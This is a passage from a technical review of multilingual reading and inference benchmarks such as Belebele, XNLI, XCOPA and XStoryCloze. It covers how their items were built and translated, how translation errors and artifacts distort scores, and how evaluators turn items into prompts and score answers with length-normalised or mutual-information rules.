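- If the right answer copies the passage word for word, at least some wrong answers should do so too.
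- The passage must be enough to answer the question, and nobody should be able to answer without it.
- Questions should avoid double negatives and vague or extreme wording such as "very" or "the most".

The work took five rounds. After each, the researchers read a sample of the questions, ran statistical checks on all of them and sent feedback to the annotators. The checks tested for patterns a model could exploit without understanding the text, such as right answers sharing more words or short phrases with the passage or the question than wrong answers did, or differing from them in length. In the last round, the researchers used these checks to remove about 20% of the questions.

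In the final set, a statistical test found no significant difference between right and wrong answers on these measures (*p* = 0.81). The same comparison did find a difference in MCTest, an older English reading test (*p* < 0.01). Bandarkar and colleagues also trained a bag-of-words classifier to answer the questions. Its best score was 28%, against a chance level of 25%, while on MCTest it reached 44%.

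These checks rule out the crudest shortcuts, but a large language model can detect much subtler patterns than a bag-of-words classifier. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a language model fine-tuned on the options alone, without the questions, scored 87% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short text. It scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a version of HellaSwag that had seemed less vulnerable when models were only prompted with the options. Running a strong model on Belebele with the passages hidden would be a more convincing check than the 28% result. It would also show how often a model already knows the answer, which is a real possibility with passages from popular wikis.

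To estimate human performance, four of the Belebele researchers each answered about 30 randomly chosen English questions. They averaged 97.6%, or about three errors in 120 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 93.1% to 99.5%. Because they had helped to design the test, they may have done better than other readers would. The study reports no human score for any other language, so the claim that fluent speakers can answer all the questions rests on the English sample and the care taken in translation.

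All the models in the original study scored below the human estimate in English, and the best reached 90.9%. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) reports 96.1% for GPT-4 and 95.9% for GPT-4o. Both scores fall within the interval for human readers, so the English part of Belebele can no longer show much difference between strong models and people.

### Why multiple choice

Many reading tests use span extraction, in which the model answers by marking part of the passage. Bandarkar and colleagues rejected this format for Belebele because it is sensitive to differences in word structure between languages. In English, the answer to "Where was she born?" might be "Helsinki", taken from the phrase "in Helsinki". Finnish expresses the whole phrase as one word, *Helsingissä*, so there is no separate name to mark. A scoring rule that works in English can therefore be too strict or too lenient in another language.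 Belebele instead asks the model to choose one of four options, which can be scored the same way in every language.

*MultiWikiQA* (2025) instead covers more than 300 languages with span-style questions. A language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles in each language, so no translation was needed. But the questions differ between languages, which could account for a gap in scores. *MultiWikiQA* also points out that Belebele has only 900 items per language and passages of about 500 characters, so it doesn't test whether a model can find something in a long text.

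Bandarkar and colleagues also decided against entailment and yes/no questions, because a model can more easily answer those from what it learned in training. For example, a model may correctly answer that dragonflies can't fold back their wings even if it isn't given the passage. A question with four options can focus on what the passage says, especially if the passage mentions all four.

Bandarkar and colleagues excluded questions from Belebele that require outside knowledge, common sense or multi-hop reasoning (combining separate facts to reach the answer). A model that fails such a question in Khmer might have understood every word and still reasoned badly. With simpler questions, a low score in Khmer more likely reflects a poor grasp of the language. Errors on XCOPA are harder to interpret because they can come from the language or from missing knowledge of the world. But Belebele's simple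 reasoning also limits how hard the test can be for a model that knows the language well, which helps explain the high English scores a year later.

### From English into 122 variants

Professional translators then translated the questions and options without machine translation, and a second person proofread and edited each translation. The translators couldn't change the FLORES-200 passages, which were already public, so they had to follow the passages' wording even when they disagreed with it. For example, if a Hungarian passage used "Jesus", the question had to use "Jesus" too instead of the Hungarian form "Jézus", because a model might otherwise fail to match the names.

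FLORES-200 had no Latin-alphabet versions of Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Nepali or Sinhala, although many people write these languages that way online. Annotators converted the text from the native scripts with the help of a transliteration program. Belebele has 900 questions in each of 122 language variants, for a total of 109,800 items. FLORES-200 also has passages in 83 more languages, so researchers can test reading in those by asking the questions in English.

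The translators found some errors in the FLORES-200 passages, particularly in low-resource languages, and had to write questions that fitted the text as it stood. The questions and options also contain errors. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of Icelandic tests, found a rather low share of faultless items in the Icelandic Belebele, which surprised the researchers. In one item, where all the options should be countries or other political entities, the translator rendered "Turkey" as *kalkúnn*, the bird.

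### Options as text to be continued

XNLI and PAWS-X are label tasks, in which every item has the same few category names as possible answers. XCOPA and Belebele are option tasks, in which each item has its own answers in ordinary language. This difference matters little for an encoder with a trained head, but a generative model can score each option directly by how likely it is to come next.

When Lin and colleagues wrote prompts for XGLM, they had to choose a word to stand for each label in XNLI and PAWS-X, such as "Also" for "neutral". For XCOPA, they only joined the premise to each option with "because" or "so". The model then compares two continuations of "The girl found a bug in her cereal, so": "she lost her appetite" and "she poured milk in the bowl". The prompt doesn't need to explain the task, because ordinary training text contains many sentences in which "so" introduces a result.

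Lin and colleagues also created XStoryCloze, which needs even less preparation because there is no connecting word to translate. Each item is a four-sentence story with a right and a wrong ending, and the model compares the two endings as a fifth sentence. Professional translators translated the items from the English Story Cloze Test into ten other languages, including Basque, Burmese and Telugu, with 1,511 test items per language. *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016), which introduced the English test, had already suggested comparing the probabilities of the two endings.

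However, the test has a serious weakness because people wrote the right and wrong endings in noticeably different styles. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (2017), a classifier that never saw the stories picked the right ending 72.4% of the time, only 2.3 points below the best system at the time. XStoryCloze translates the same 2016 version of the test. Translation may blur the differences in style, but a score in the low seventies still doesn't prove that a model followed the story.

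XWinograd is another test of this type, in which the model has to identify what a pronoun refers to. In "The town councilors refused to give the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilors. To test a generative model, evaluators replace the pronoun with each candidate and check which version the model assigns the higher probability. Tikhonov and Ryabinin (2021), in *It's All in the Heads*, assembled the dataset from existing collections in six languages, discarding about 29% of the items because they didn't fit the common format. The number of items ranges from 2,325 in English and 959 in Japanese to 83 in French and only 16 in Chinese, where a single answer changes the score by more than six points. The items also differ between languages, so XWinograd, unlike the other tests, can't be used to compare a model's performance on the same questions across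 languages.

This approach suits Belebele less well. "Hiding spaces" is a reasonable reply to the question about folded wings, but many questions make sense only when the reader can see all the options. The second question about insects asks which of four things the passage does not mention as affected by their ability to fly. The answer is "life span", but without the list, "eye colour" would be just as correct. Bandarkar and colleagues avoided this problem by showing all the options and asking for a letter, but the model must then give an arbitrary label again, though this one refers to text in the prompt. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) leaves out the letters. It shows the model three solved examples and lists the options as plain lines of text, and the model has to write out the beginning of the right one.

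## What translation does to the items

All four benchmarks began as English text. Translating it gives every language the same items, so scores can be compared across languages. Researchers can also mix languages within an item. Conneau and colleagues note that an XNLI premise in Urdu could be paired with a hypothesis in Bulgarian, and that mixing languages this way gives more than 1.5 million possible pairs.

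The comparison is valid only if each translated item keeps the original's answer and difficulty, and translation can change either in several ways.

### Labels that no longer fit

XNLI's translators never saw the labels, which the researchers later copied from the English items. In one English item, "standing" in the premise entails "upright" in the hypothesis. The Chinese translator translated "upright" as "sitting upright", which contradicts the premise. The label is still entailment, so a model that correctly predicts contradiction is marked wrong.

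Conneau and colleagues had trouble finding such cases and concluded that they were rare. To check this, they had two bilingual annotators label 100 items in English and another 100 in French. The annotators recovered the official label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French. This is reassuring for French, but Conneau and colleagues didn't repeat the check in the other 13 languages.

In *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) had native speakers of Hindi and Urdu label 200 random items in each language, and then another 200 that Google Translate had produced from the English. The table shows how often the speakers' labels matched the official ones.

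| Version | English | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI's own text | 90.5% | 66.5% | 60% |
| Google Translate from English | – | 80% | 71% |

Some of the loss may come from the annotators, who agreed with each other less in Hindi and Urdu than in English. But that affects both the human and the machine translations, so the machine translations serve as a rough control. They kept the label more often than the human translations did, by 13.5 points in Hindi and 11 in Urdu, which suggests that XNLI's human translations caused at least that much of the loss.

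Some of the errors are misreadings. In one English item, the premise describes a day as "pretty scary" and the hypothesis describes it as relaxing, so the label is contradiction. The Urdu translator took "pretty" to mean beautiful and left out "scary". A beautiful day may well be relaxing, so XLM-R's prediction of "neutral" was reasonable.

Such errors lower the scores of every model. XLM-R, fine-tuned on English, scored 74.0% on XNLI's Urdu text and 81.8% on Google's Urdu translation of the same items. The scores were 72.7% and 77.3% in Swahili, and 83.5% and 85.3% in French. The errors are therefore worst in languages where models are already weak, and they make the gap to English look larger than it is.

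Agrawal and colleagues probably overstate how much poor translation widens the gap between English and other languages. In one experiment, their model scored 89.2% in English and averaged 81.7% in the other languages, a gap of 7.5 points. They report that better translations reduce the gap to 2.7 points, but that figure comes from text that Google translated into each language and then back into English, so the model was reading English. When the model read Google's translations in the other languages, it averaged 84.7%, a gap of 4.5 points. With these translations, the gap falls from 13.6 to 6.3 points for Urdu, but only from 14.5 to 10.3 for Swahili.

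*XNLI 2.0* (2023) also argues that the original translations are deficient, and proposes replacing them with machine translations from newer cloud tools. This would probably help in Urdu, but Agrawal and colleagues' annotators still disagreed with the label on 29% of the machine-translated Urdu items.

XCOPA has better protection against this, because its translators answered each English item first and had to keep that answer right in the translation.

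### Sentences translated separately

Conneau and colleagues had the premise and hypothesis translated separately so that translators wouldn't add context from one to the other. But a word that occurs in both English sentences may then get two different translations. A Spanish translator who saw both sentences would probably repeat the word for "car", but one who saw them separately might write *coche* in one and *automóvil* in the other.

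This matters because models fine-tuned on MultiNLI tend to answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. To measure the effect, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, machine-translated the English training sentences into Finnish and back, one sentence at a time. The training data kept the same language, number of examples and labels, but had now been through a process similar to the one that produced the test items. XLM-R's average on XNLI's development set rose from 81.0% to 83.2%.

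To find out whether the new training data was simply better, they also needed a test that was not originally written in English. They took premises from five Spanish websites, including a newspaper and a celebrity magazine, and asked native speakers to write the hypotheses in Spanish. Professional translators then put the 2,490 items into English. The table shows XLM-R's accuracy with each kind of training data.

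| Test text | Original English training data | Training data translated to Finnish and back |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, English original | 90.5% | 89.7% |
| XNLI, Spanish translation | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| New test, Spanish original | 81.0% | 80.8% |
| New test, English translation | 77.5% | 78.8% |

The new training data helped with translated text in both languages, but not with original text in either. The gain therefore comes from training and testing on translated text, regardless of the language.

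The model's answers also fit the explanation based on shared words. A third of XNLI items are entailments, but XLM-R with ordinary training predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English items and only 27.0% of the items in other languages. Training on the back-translated data raised the figure for other languages to 33.1%. Shifting the scores of the three labels until the model predicted each one equally often raised its average accuracy from 81.0% to 82.4%, more than half the gain from training on back-translated data.

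Artetxe and colleagues conclude that XNLI results overstate how much ability models lose outside English, since part of the loss comes from moving to translated text. They also conclude that earlier comparisons were unfair to translate-test, where a human translates the item out of English and a machine then translates it back. With matching training data, the English model RoBERTa improved from 77.7% to 82.3% in this setting. Translate-train had been getting the same benefit by accident. A model trained on Finnish translations did almost as well on Spanish as one trained on Spanish translations, so training in the test language mattered little.

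The new training data raised RoBERTa's score from 64.9% to 80.6% on English items designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, but lowered it from 72.9% to 56.6% on items that test opposites. Artetxe and colleagues concede that one could blame the English original instead, because answering "entailment" when words match is a shortcut, and separate translation makes it less useful.

A generative model that is only prompted hasn't learned from MultiNLI to rely on word overlap, so the change in overlap should affect it less. Wrong labels still affect it as much as they affect any other model.

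PAWS-X has a related problem with names, which are sometimes translated differently in the two sentences of a pair. Yang and colleagues employed 10 to 20 translators per language and showed them each sentence on its own. In one German pair, the name of a character called "Slovak" is unchanged in the first sentence but becomes *Slowake*, the word for a person from Slovakia, in the second. In a Chinese pair about a merger of scout councils, one translator left "Four Rivers" and "Audubon" in English and the other translated both. The original pairs share nearly all their words by design, so these inconsistencies add differences unrelated to the label. Yang and colleagues blame them for some of the items that their best system got right in only half the languages.

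Agrawal and colleagues found signs of the same problem when they compared the human translations with machine translations. XLM-R scored 80.8% on the human version in Korean and 85.7% on the machine version. In Chinese the scores were 84.2% and 88.6%, while in French they were almost equal. Yang and colleagues attributed the weaker Chinese and Korean results to distance from English, but the translations may therefore explain part of the weakness.

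XCOPA and Belebele are less prone to this problem because one person translated each XCOPA item as a whole, and Belebele's translators could see the passage while translating the questions.

### Translationese and inherited errors in Belebele

Even an accurate translation tends to differ from text originally written in the language. Linguists call these differences translationese. Typical features are simpler wording, explicit statements of what the original only implied, and sentence structures carried over from the source language.

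Bandarkar and colleagues knew that making the questions follow the wording of the FLORES-200 passages might increase translationese, but they considered equal difficulty across languages more important. They are inconsistent about whether they achieved it. In the main text they describe Belebele as "an equivalent challenge in all languages", but in the limitations section they warn that translationese may mean scores in other languages are not directly comparable with English scores.

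Translationese probably raises scores. Choenni and colleagues argue that text with English patterns makes transfer from English easier, so a model may score higher in a language than it would on ordinary writing. But unnatural wording could also lower the score of a generative model that compares the probabilities of the options, because the model might give a clumsy translation of the right answer a lower probability than a more fluent wrong one.

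The errors Belebele inherited from FLORES-200 reduce scores more clearly. Bandarkar and colleagues describe them as rare, and some are only differences of style or dialect. But they are most common in low-resource languages, so Belebele's text, like XNLI's, is least reliable in the languages where models are weakest. Without a relabelling study like the one for Hindi and Urdu, it is hard to say how much of a low score in such a language is due to the model.

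### American settings in other languages

American English speakers wrote the COPA items, and many of the items rely on familiarity with American life. The *XCOPA* paper lists objects such as bowling balls and hamburgers, traffic rules involving parking meters and parallel parking, and institutions such as mortgages, lobbyists and the judge's gavel. Some expressions, such as putting a caller on hold, were also a problem.

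Translators could paraphrase these, replace them with something similar or use a loan word, and each choice has a drawback. The Tamil version has *paulin pantu*, a phonetic spelling of "bowling ball". This keeps the item the same as in English, but a Tamil speaker who has never seen bowling may not know that the ball is heavy. A local substitute would read more naturally, but the Tamil and English items would no longer match exactly.

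Cultural differences seem to have changed few of the answers. In the validation set, at least one translator disagreed with the majority on 16 of the 100 items, and XCOPA attributes only two of these disagreements to culture. However, the translators all knew English well enough to answer the original items, so they were probably more familiar with American life than most speakers of Quechua or Haitian Creole.

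Translation also leaves out whatever the English authors didn't think of. Choenni and colleagues mention a study in which a model understood "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree" but failed on an Indonesian saying, "Bamboo shoots are not far from the clump". A test translated from English would contain only the first. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that, because they put comparability first, Belebele does not capture levels of formality or cultural values. Tests written separately in each language can include such material, but their items are then not identical across languages.

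### Machine translation into 198 languages

Professional translation is too expensive for most of the world's languages. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues tested whether machine translation could replace it. They used NLLB, an open translation model that covers about 200 languages, to translate XNLI, PAWS-X, XCOPA and XStoryCloze into 198 languages. They tested XLM-R, fine-tuned on English data, and two instruction-tuned generative models, BLOOMz and Aya, which they prompted without examples. For the generative models, they left out PAWS-X and merged two of XNLI's labels, as in the study's 2024 preprint.

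Twenty-five of the languages also have a human translation of at least one test, so the researchers could compare the two versions. The scores were usually close. The paper gives the average difference as below 1.5 points in its introduction and 2.6 points in the main text, while its rounded scores give about two points. The languages also ranked in a similar order. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical, ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 across the ten combinations of model and test. These figures average 0.87, although the introduction gives 0.95.

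The gap was much larger in some individual languages. On XStoryCloze in Burmese, Aya scored 94% on the human translation and 86% on the machine translation, and it also lost eight points in Basque and in Russian. XLM-R's XCOPA score in Quechua was higher on the machine version, at 59% against 49%. XLM-R also did better on the machine version of XNLI in Urdu (78% against 71%), Hindi (80% against 75%) and Swahili (74% against 70%). Rajaee and colleagues suspect that translationese explains such gains, but the relabelling results suggest that faulty human translations also contributed in Hindi and Urdu.

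To find out what went wrong in the machine translations, they asked another language model, Gemma 3, to list the errors in each item and mark them as major or minor. On all three tests they examined, the most common kind was a mistranslation or omission. The number of major errors depended on both language and task:

- On XCOPA, the average ranged from 0.67 per item in Italian to 2.30 in Quechua.
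- On XStoryCloze, which has longer items, it ranged from 1.03 in Spanish to 2.19 in Basque.
- On XNLI, it ranged from 0.96 in Spanish to 1.66 in Swahili.

Items that Aya got right in the human version but wrong in the machine version usually had slightly more major errors than average, except on XCOPA in Italian and Tamil, where they had fewer.

These counts are probably too high. In one of the paper's examples, the English is "I am certain as to the reason why" and the Spanish is "Estoy seguro de la razón". This is an acceptable translation, but Gemma counted the missing "as to" as a major error. When items with more than two major errors were removed, the gap between the human and machine versions shrank in 12 of 35 combinations of test and language, stayed the same in 19, often because there was little gap to begin with, and grew in four, more than doubling for Basque on XStoryCloze. Rajaee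 and colleagues recommend this kind of filtering, but their results only weakly support it.

### Do the benchmarks flatter low-resource languages?

Rajaee and colleagues had test sets in so many languages that they could check whether the few low-resource languages in each benchmark are typical. They counted a language as low-resource if it made up more than 0% but less than 0.1% of a model's training text. The table compares each model's average over the low-resource languages in the original benchmark with its average over all the low-resource languages they tested.

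| Test | Model | Languages in the benchmark | All low-resource languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | XLM-R | 74.4% | 71.9% | +2.5 |
| XNLI, two labels | BLOOMz | 70.9% | 68.3% | +2.6 |
| XNLI, two labels | Aya | 73.5% | 75.5% | −2.0 |
| XCOPA | XLM-R | 66.4% | 61.7% | +4.7 |
| XCOPA | BLOOMz | 63.0% | 54.3% | +8.7 |
| XCOPA | Aya | 82.8% | 79.8% | +3.0 |
| XStoryCloze | XLM-R | 74.1% | 69.9% | +4.2 |
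| XStoryCloze | BLOOMz | 79.4% | 64.5% | +14.9 |
| XStoryCloze | Aya | 85.5% | 86.4% | −0.9 |

In seven of the nine rows, scores on the benchmark's own languages overstate performance. The paper concludes that benchmarks overstate performance on low-resource languages by up to 8.7 points, although its figures for BLOOMz on XStoryCloze differ by more than that. For languages with plenty of training text, the two averages were mostly closer.

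The size of the effect is uncertain because some of the benchmark averages seem to be scores for a single language. BLOOMz's three figures match its scores on the machine-translated Swahili items, so the largest differences in the table probably compare Swahili alone with 21 languages. XLM-R's 66.4% on XCOPA looks like its score on the human translation into Swahili. It scored 58% on the machine translation, and using that figure would reverse the result.

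Translation quality could also explain some of the difference. NLLB's output matched human reference translations less closely in low-resource languages than in others, so the added languages may have worse test items, and models may also be weaker in them. Separating these two effects would require human translations in those languages. Swahili, which has tens of millions of speakers and appears in several benchmarks, is still plausibly easier for models than a typical low-resource language.

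### Where machine translation is good enough

The preprint by Choenni and colleagues called machine translation "a valid alternative" to human translation for test sets. The 2025 version says more cautiously that it is not yet fully reliable. The evidence supports using machine translation to estimate roughly which languages a model handles well, provided the tasks are made of complete sentences and the translation system handles those languages well. It is also an inexpensive way to check human translations. If a model does much better on a machine translation than on the human translation of the same English items, as XLM-R did in Urdu, the human version is worth checking.

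Machine translation is less suitable for reporting a score in a single language, where the score can be off by eight or ten points. It is riskiest in languages that have no human translation to compare against, which are also the languages where people most want to use it.

Belebele would be harder to extend this way than the tests in the study. Rajaee and colleagues warn that NLLB tends to omit sentences when translating a paragraph and adds made-up content when translating short phrases such as names and dates. Belebele's passages average four sentences, and its answer options average about four words. Translating the passages one sentence at a time would avoid the omissions but could make names and repeated words inconsistent, as in PAWS-X.

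A machine-translated test is also unsuitable for comparing translate-test with direct prompting. Agrawal and colleagues' XLM-R scored 71.9% when Google translated XNLI's human-translated Swahili text into English, but 83.6% when Google had also produced the Swahili. Some of that difference comes from errors in the human translation, but a system may also translate its own output back more accurately, which would favour translate-test.

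## How an item becomes a prompt and an answer becomes a score

To run an autoregressive model on XNLI or Belebele, an evaluator needs a template that turns each item into a prompt and a rule that turns the model's probabilities or written reply into an answer. The XNLI, PAWS-X and XCOPA papers tested encoders and provide no official template or rule.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how research groups adapted the older tests independently, made different choices and often didn't report them. Biderman and colleagues develop the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program for running such tests. For benchmarks that predate prompting, they use the method from the first paper that turned the test into prompts.

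Evaluators mostly use one of three procedures. In the cloze formulation, they compare the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option. In the multiple-choice formulation, they list the options with letters in the prompt and compare the probabilities of the letters. In free generation, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for the answer.

### Comparing the text of each option

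The cloze formulation suits XCOPA best, because its options can simply continue the premise. The inputs are a prompt *x*, such as "The girl found a bug in her cereal, so", and a list of options. The output is one number per option, the logarithm of its probability after the prompt. For an option *a* made up of *m* tokens, this is

log *P*(*a* | *x*) = Σⱼ log *P*(*a*ⱼ | *x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ⱼ₋₁), with *j* running from 1 to *m*.

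Probabilities of whole sentences are tiny, and logarithms turn their products into manageable sums. The results are negative, and a number closer to zero means a more probable text. Biderman and colleagues set out the computation:

1. Join the tokens of the prompt and the option, leaving off the last one, since nothing after it needs predicting.
2. Run the sequence through the model once. An autoregressive model gives a prediction for the next token at every position in the same run.
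3. Look up the log-probability that the model gave to each token of the option, and add these up.
4. Repeat for the other options and choose the one with the highest total.

XCOPA therefore takes two runs per item. Belebele takes four, each of which normally includes the whole passage.

XNLI and PAWS-X have no option texts, so their templates need label words. These are the English templates that Lin and colleagues wrote for XGLM:

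| Benchmark | Template | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI | {premise}, right? ___, {hypothesis} | Yes (entailment), Also (neutral), No (contradiction) |
| PAWS-X | {sentence 1}, right? ___, {sentence 2} | Yes (paraphrase), No (not a paraphrase) |
| XCOPA, cause | {premise} because ___ | The text of each option |
| XCOPA, result | {premise} so ___ | The text of each option |

Filling in three XNLI items with their correct labels, and tidying the punctuation, gives:

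- You don't have to stay there, right? Yes, you can leave.
- During the Depression it was the poorest area, close to starvation, right? Also, the Great Depression lasted more than ten years.
- We have been doing this for 85 years, right? No, we have only just started doing this.

All three could occur in ordinary conversation, so the template avoids the problem with labels such as "neutral". The template is less natural for PAWS-X. "Flights from New York to Florida, right? No, flights from Florida to New York" is a plausible correction, but people seldom say "yes" and then repeat the whole phrase in a different order.

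The label word comes in the middle, so the hypothesis is part of what the model has to predict. With *p* for the premise and *h* for the hypothesis, the score for entailment has two parts:

log *P*("Yes, *h*" | "*p*, right?") = log *P*("Yes," | "*p*, right?") + log *P*(*h* | "*p*, right? Yes,")

The first part measures how likely "Yes" is as a reply to the premise, and the second measures how likely the hypothesis is after that reply. The hypothesis has the same words in all three versions, but its probability changes with the label word before it. GPT-3's prompts always put the gap at the end, but Lin and colleagues allowed it anywhere because this worked better on some tasks.

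The LM Evaluation Harness uses the same XNLI template. According to its notes, the answer is the version whose full text, including the premise, has the highest probability. Scoring the premise doesn't change the answer, because it adds the same log-probability to all three totals.

### Comparing letters

For Belebele, evaluators usually show the model all the options. In the harness, the prompt has the passage after "P:" and the question after "Q:", then the four options on separate lines after "A:", "B:", "C:" and "D:", and it ends with "Answer:". This closely follows the format of MMLU, an English benchmark of exam questions. The answer is the letter with the highest probability:

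*ŷ* = argmax log *P*(*ℓ* | *x*), where *ℓ* is A, B, C or D

Each answer letter is normally a single token, so one run of the model gives all four probabilities, and an option's length doesn't affect its score. Belebele's 900 questions therefore take 900 runs per language instead of 3,600.

The procedure compares only the probabilities of the four letters. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 5% to B, 1% to each of the other three letters, and the remaining 92% to other tokens, such as a line break. The answer still counts as B. As with a classification head, the output is always a valid answer, even if the model wouldn't have written one.

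The drawback is that the model has to connect a letter with the text beside it. Models early in training can't yet do this and choose at random, which is why *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) used the cloze formulation. It compared versions of a web text collection in over 1,000 languages by training small models on each.

A hybrid formulation lists the options in the prompt but compares the probabilities of their full texts. On Belebele, this would give the model all the options without requiring it to answer with a letter. But the options differ in length, so the evaluator has to decide how to adjust for length, as in the cloze formulation.

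### Extracting an answer from written text

In free generation, the model writes a text *g* in response to a prompt, which often includes an instruction such as "reply with the letter of the right answer". A program then applies an extraction rule *f* to *g*. The item scores 1 if *f*(*g*) equals the correct answer *y* and 0 otherwise.

Evaluators often have to use free generation because many companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text and hides or restricts the probabilities. Biderman and colleagues also see free generation as closer to how people use chatbots, whereas comparing probabilities is better for small models and base models, which may give the right option the highest probability without being able to write a usable reply.

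The evaluator has to choose how the model picks its tokens. Always taking the most probable token normally gives the same reply each time. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities makes the replies vary, so the score can change between runs.

The extraction rule is usually a regular expression, a pattern that a program searches for in text. Simple patterns go wrong easily. A rule that takes the first standalone capital letter from A to D would find "A" in the reply "A close reading of the passage points to C". A model answering in Russian might use the Cyrillic letters А, В or С, which look like the Latin ones but are encoded as different characters, so the rule would find nothing.

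A model may also answer correctly in words when the rule expects a letter, or reply in the wrong language. The score then reflects both whether the model knew the answer and whether it gave it in the expected form. Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing the extraction code and the model's replies, because other researchers need them to separate knowledge from format.

### Allowing for length

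When options differ in length, the total log-probability favours short ones, because each extra token adds a negative number. *Multiple Choice Normalization*, a technical note from EleutherAI, the group behind the harness, compares four scoring rules. Here *x*₀ is a prompt without the premise.

| Rule | Score of option *a* |
|---|---|
| Total | log *P*(*a* \| *x*) |
| Per token | log *P*(*a* \| *x*) / number of tokens in *a* |
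| Per character or byte | log *P*(*a* \| *x*) / number of characters or bytes in *a* |
| Subtraction | log *P*(*a* \| *x*) − log *P*(*a* \| *x*₀) |

For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues used the per-token rule on most tasks. The harness leaves it out because the result depends on the tokenizer. Two models could give every text the same probability and still choose different answers, because one model's tokenizer splits a word into more tokens than the other's. Penedo and colleagues could use the rule safely because all the models they compared had the same tokenizer.

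The harness divides each option's log-probability by its length in bytes, the units in which computers store text. A Latin letter takes one byte and a letter in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, takes three. This rarely affects the answer, since both options of a Hindi item are in Devanagari and the difference largely cancels out. It can matter if one option contains a number or a name in Latin letters.

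In the harness's results, "acc" is the accuracy under the total rule and "acc_norm" is the accuracy under the per-byte rule. Both come from the same run, so a published score is hard to interpret unless the researchers report which one they used.

Lin and colleagues used the per-token average for XGLM, but left out any opening words shared by all the options. In the cereal item, both options begin with "she", which has the same probability in each. Including it would pull the two averages closer together, and would change the shorter option's average more. Lin and colleagues chose this rule by comparing several on development data, so their zero-shot scores involved some labelled items, although the model never saw them.

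### When correct answers compete

A right answer can have a low probability because of its wording as well as its length. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and has to choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Someone reading the list would pick the whirlpool bath. A model that doesn't see the list spreads its probability over everything that could come next, and most of what it gives to the right idea goes to "bathtub" or "a bathtub". These aren't among the options, so "whirlpool bath" can get a lower probability than a worse answer with a more common name.

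Holtzman and colleagues call this surface-form competition, meaning that different wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability. When they asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" but "U.S. of A." a lower one, although both names mean the same country.

The subtraction rule corrects for this by measuring how much the premise raises the probability of an option. "Whirlpool bath" is improbable in any context, so the rule compares its probability given the premise with its already low probability without the premise. In information theory, this difference is called the pointwise mutual information between the premise and the option.

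The starting point depends on what replaces the premise. With no text, the estimates varied widely because these models had little training in predicting fragments from the middle of a document. Holtzman and colleagues therefore kept a short piece of the template, such as "because" for COPA items that ask for a cause. The harness allows an empty text, a special token that marks the start of a document, or a placeholder such as "Answer:", so two researchers who both report using the subtraction rule may have computed their scores differently.

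The log-probability without the premise can also show whether the options themselves contain hints. They do if choosing the option with the highest value already gives good accuracy. XCOPA found similar hints when it hid the premise from its encoder.

Surface-form competition is probably worse in some of the languages these benchmarks cover. Hindi written in Latin letters has no standard spelling, so in that version of Belebele each word's probability is split among several spellings. Clumsily translated options similarly lose probability to more natural wordings. Subtraction should help in both cases, because an odd spelling or phrase is improbable with or without the premise.

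### An invented example

Suppose someone translates the cereal item into a language where the word for "appetite" is rare, and the tokenizer splits it into many pieces. The figures here are invented.

| | Right option | Wrong option | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 8 | 5 | |
| Characters | 21 | 27 | |
| Log-probability without the premise | −24.0 | −17.0 | |
| Total | −16.0 | −14.0 | Wrong |
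| Per token | −16.0 / 8 = −2.0 | −14.0 / 5 = −2.8 | Right |
| Per character | −16.0 / 21 = −0.76 | −14.0 / 27 = −0.52 | Wrong |
| Subtraction | −16.0 + 24.0 = 8.0 | −14.0 + 17.0 = 3.0 | Right |

The total rule picks the wrong option because text about pouring milk is common and the right option contains a rare word. Dividing by the number of characters favors the wrong option even more, because it is longer.

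The per-token rule gets the item right, but only because of how the tokenizer split the rare word. If the tokenizer had split the right option into five tokens instead of eight, with the same total, the average would have been −3.2 and the rule would have picked the wrong option.

Subtraction comes closest to the purpose of the test. The premise makes the right option about 3,000 times more probable (*e*⁸) and the wrong one about 20 times more probable (*e*³). But subtraction can also fail. If the right option had scored −18.0 without the premise, its gain would have been only 2.0, and the wrong option would have won with a gain of 3.0.

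### Label words in other languages

A template in the language of the test needs its own label words. Lin and colleagues had native speakers write XNLI templates in several languages, including these two:

| Language | Template | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | {premise}, ¿verdad? ___, {hypothesis} | Sí | Además | No |
| Chinese | {premise} ___, {hypothesis} | 由此可知 | 同时 | 所以,不可能 |

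The Spanish version follows the English one closely. The Chinese version drops the question and joins the sentences with phrases that mean roughly "from this one can tell", "at the same time" and "so it is impossible that". The joined sentences no longer form a conversation, so an XNLI score in Chinese comes from a somewhat different task than one in Spanish.

The Chinese phrases are also four, two and five characters long. XGLM's tokens average 1.4 characters in Chinese, so the phrases probably differ in token count too. Under the total rule, the short phrase for "neutral" would have an advantage before the model reached the hypothesis. Per-token scoring reduces this problem but makes the result depend on the tokenizer. When a label word has several tokens, evaluators also can't use the shortcut of reading all the labels' probabilities from a single run.

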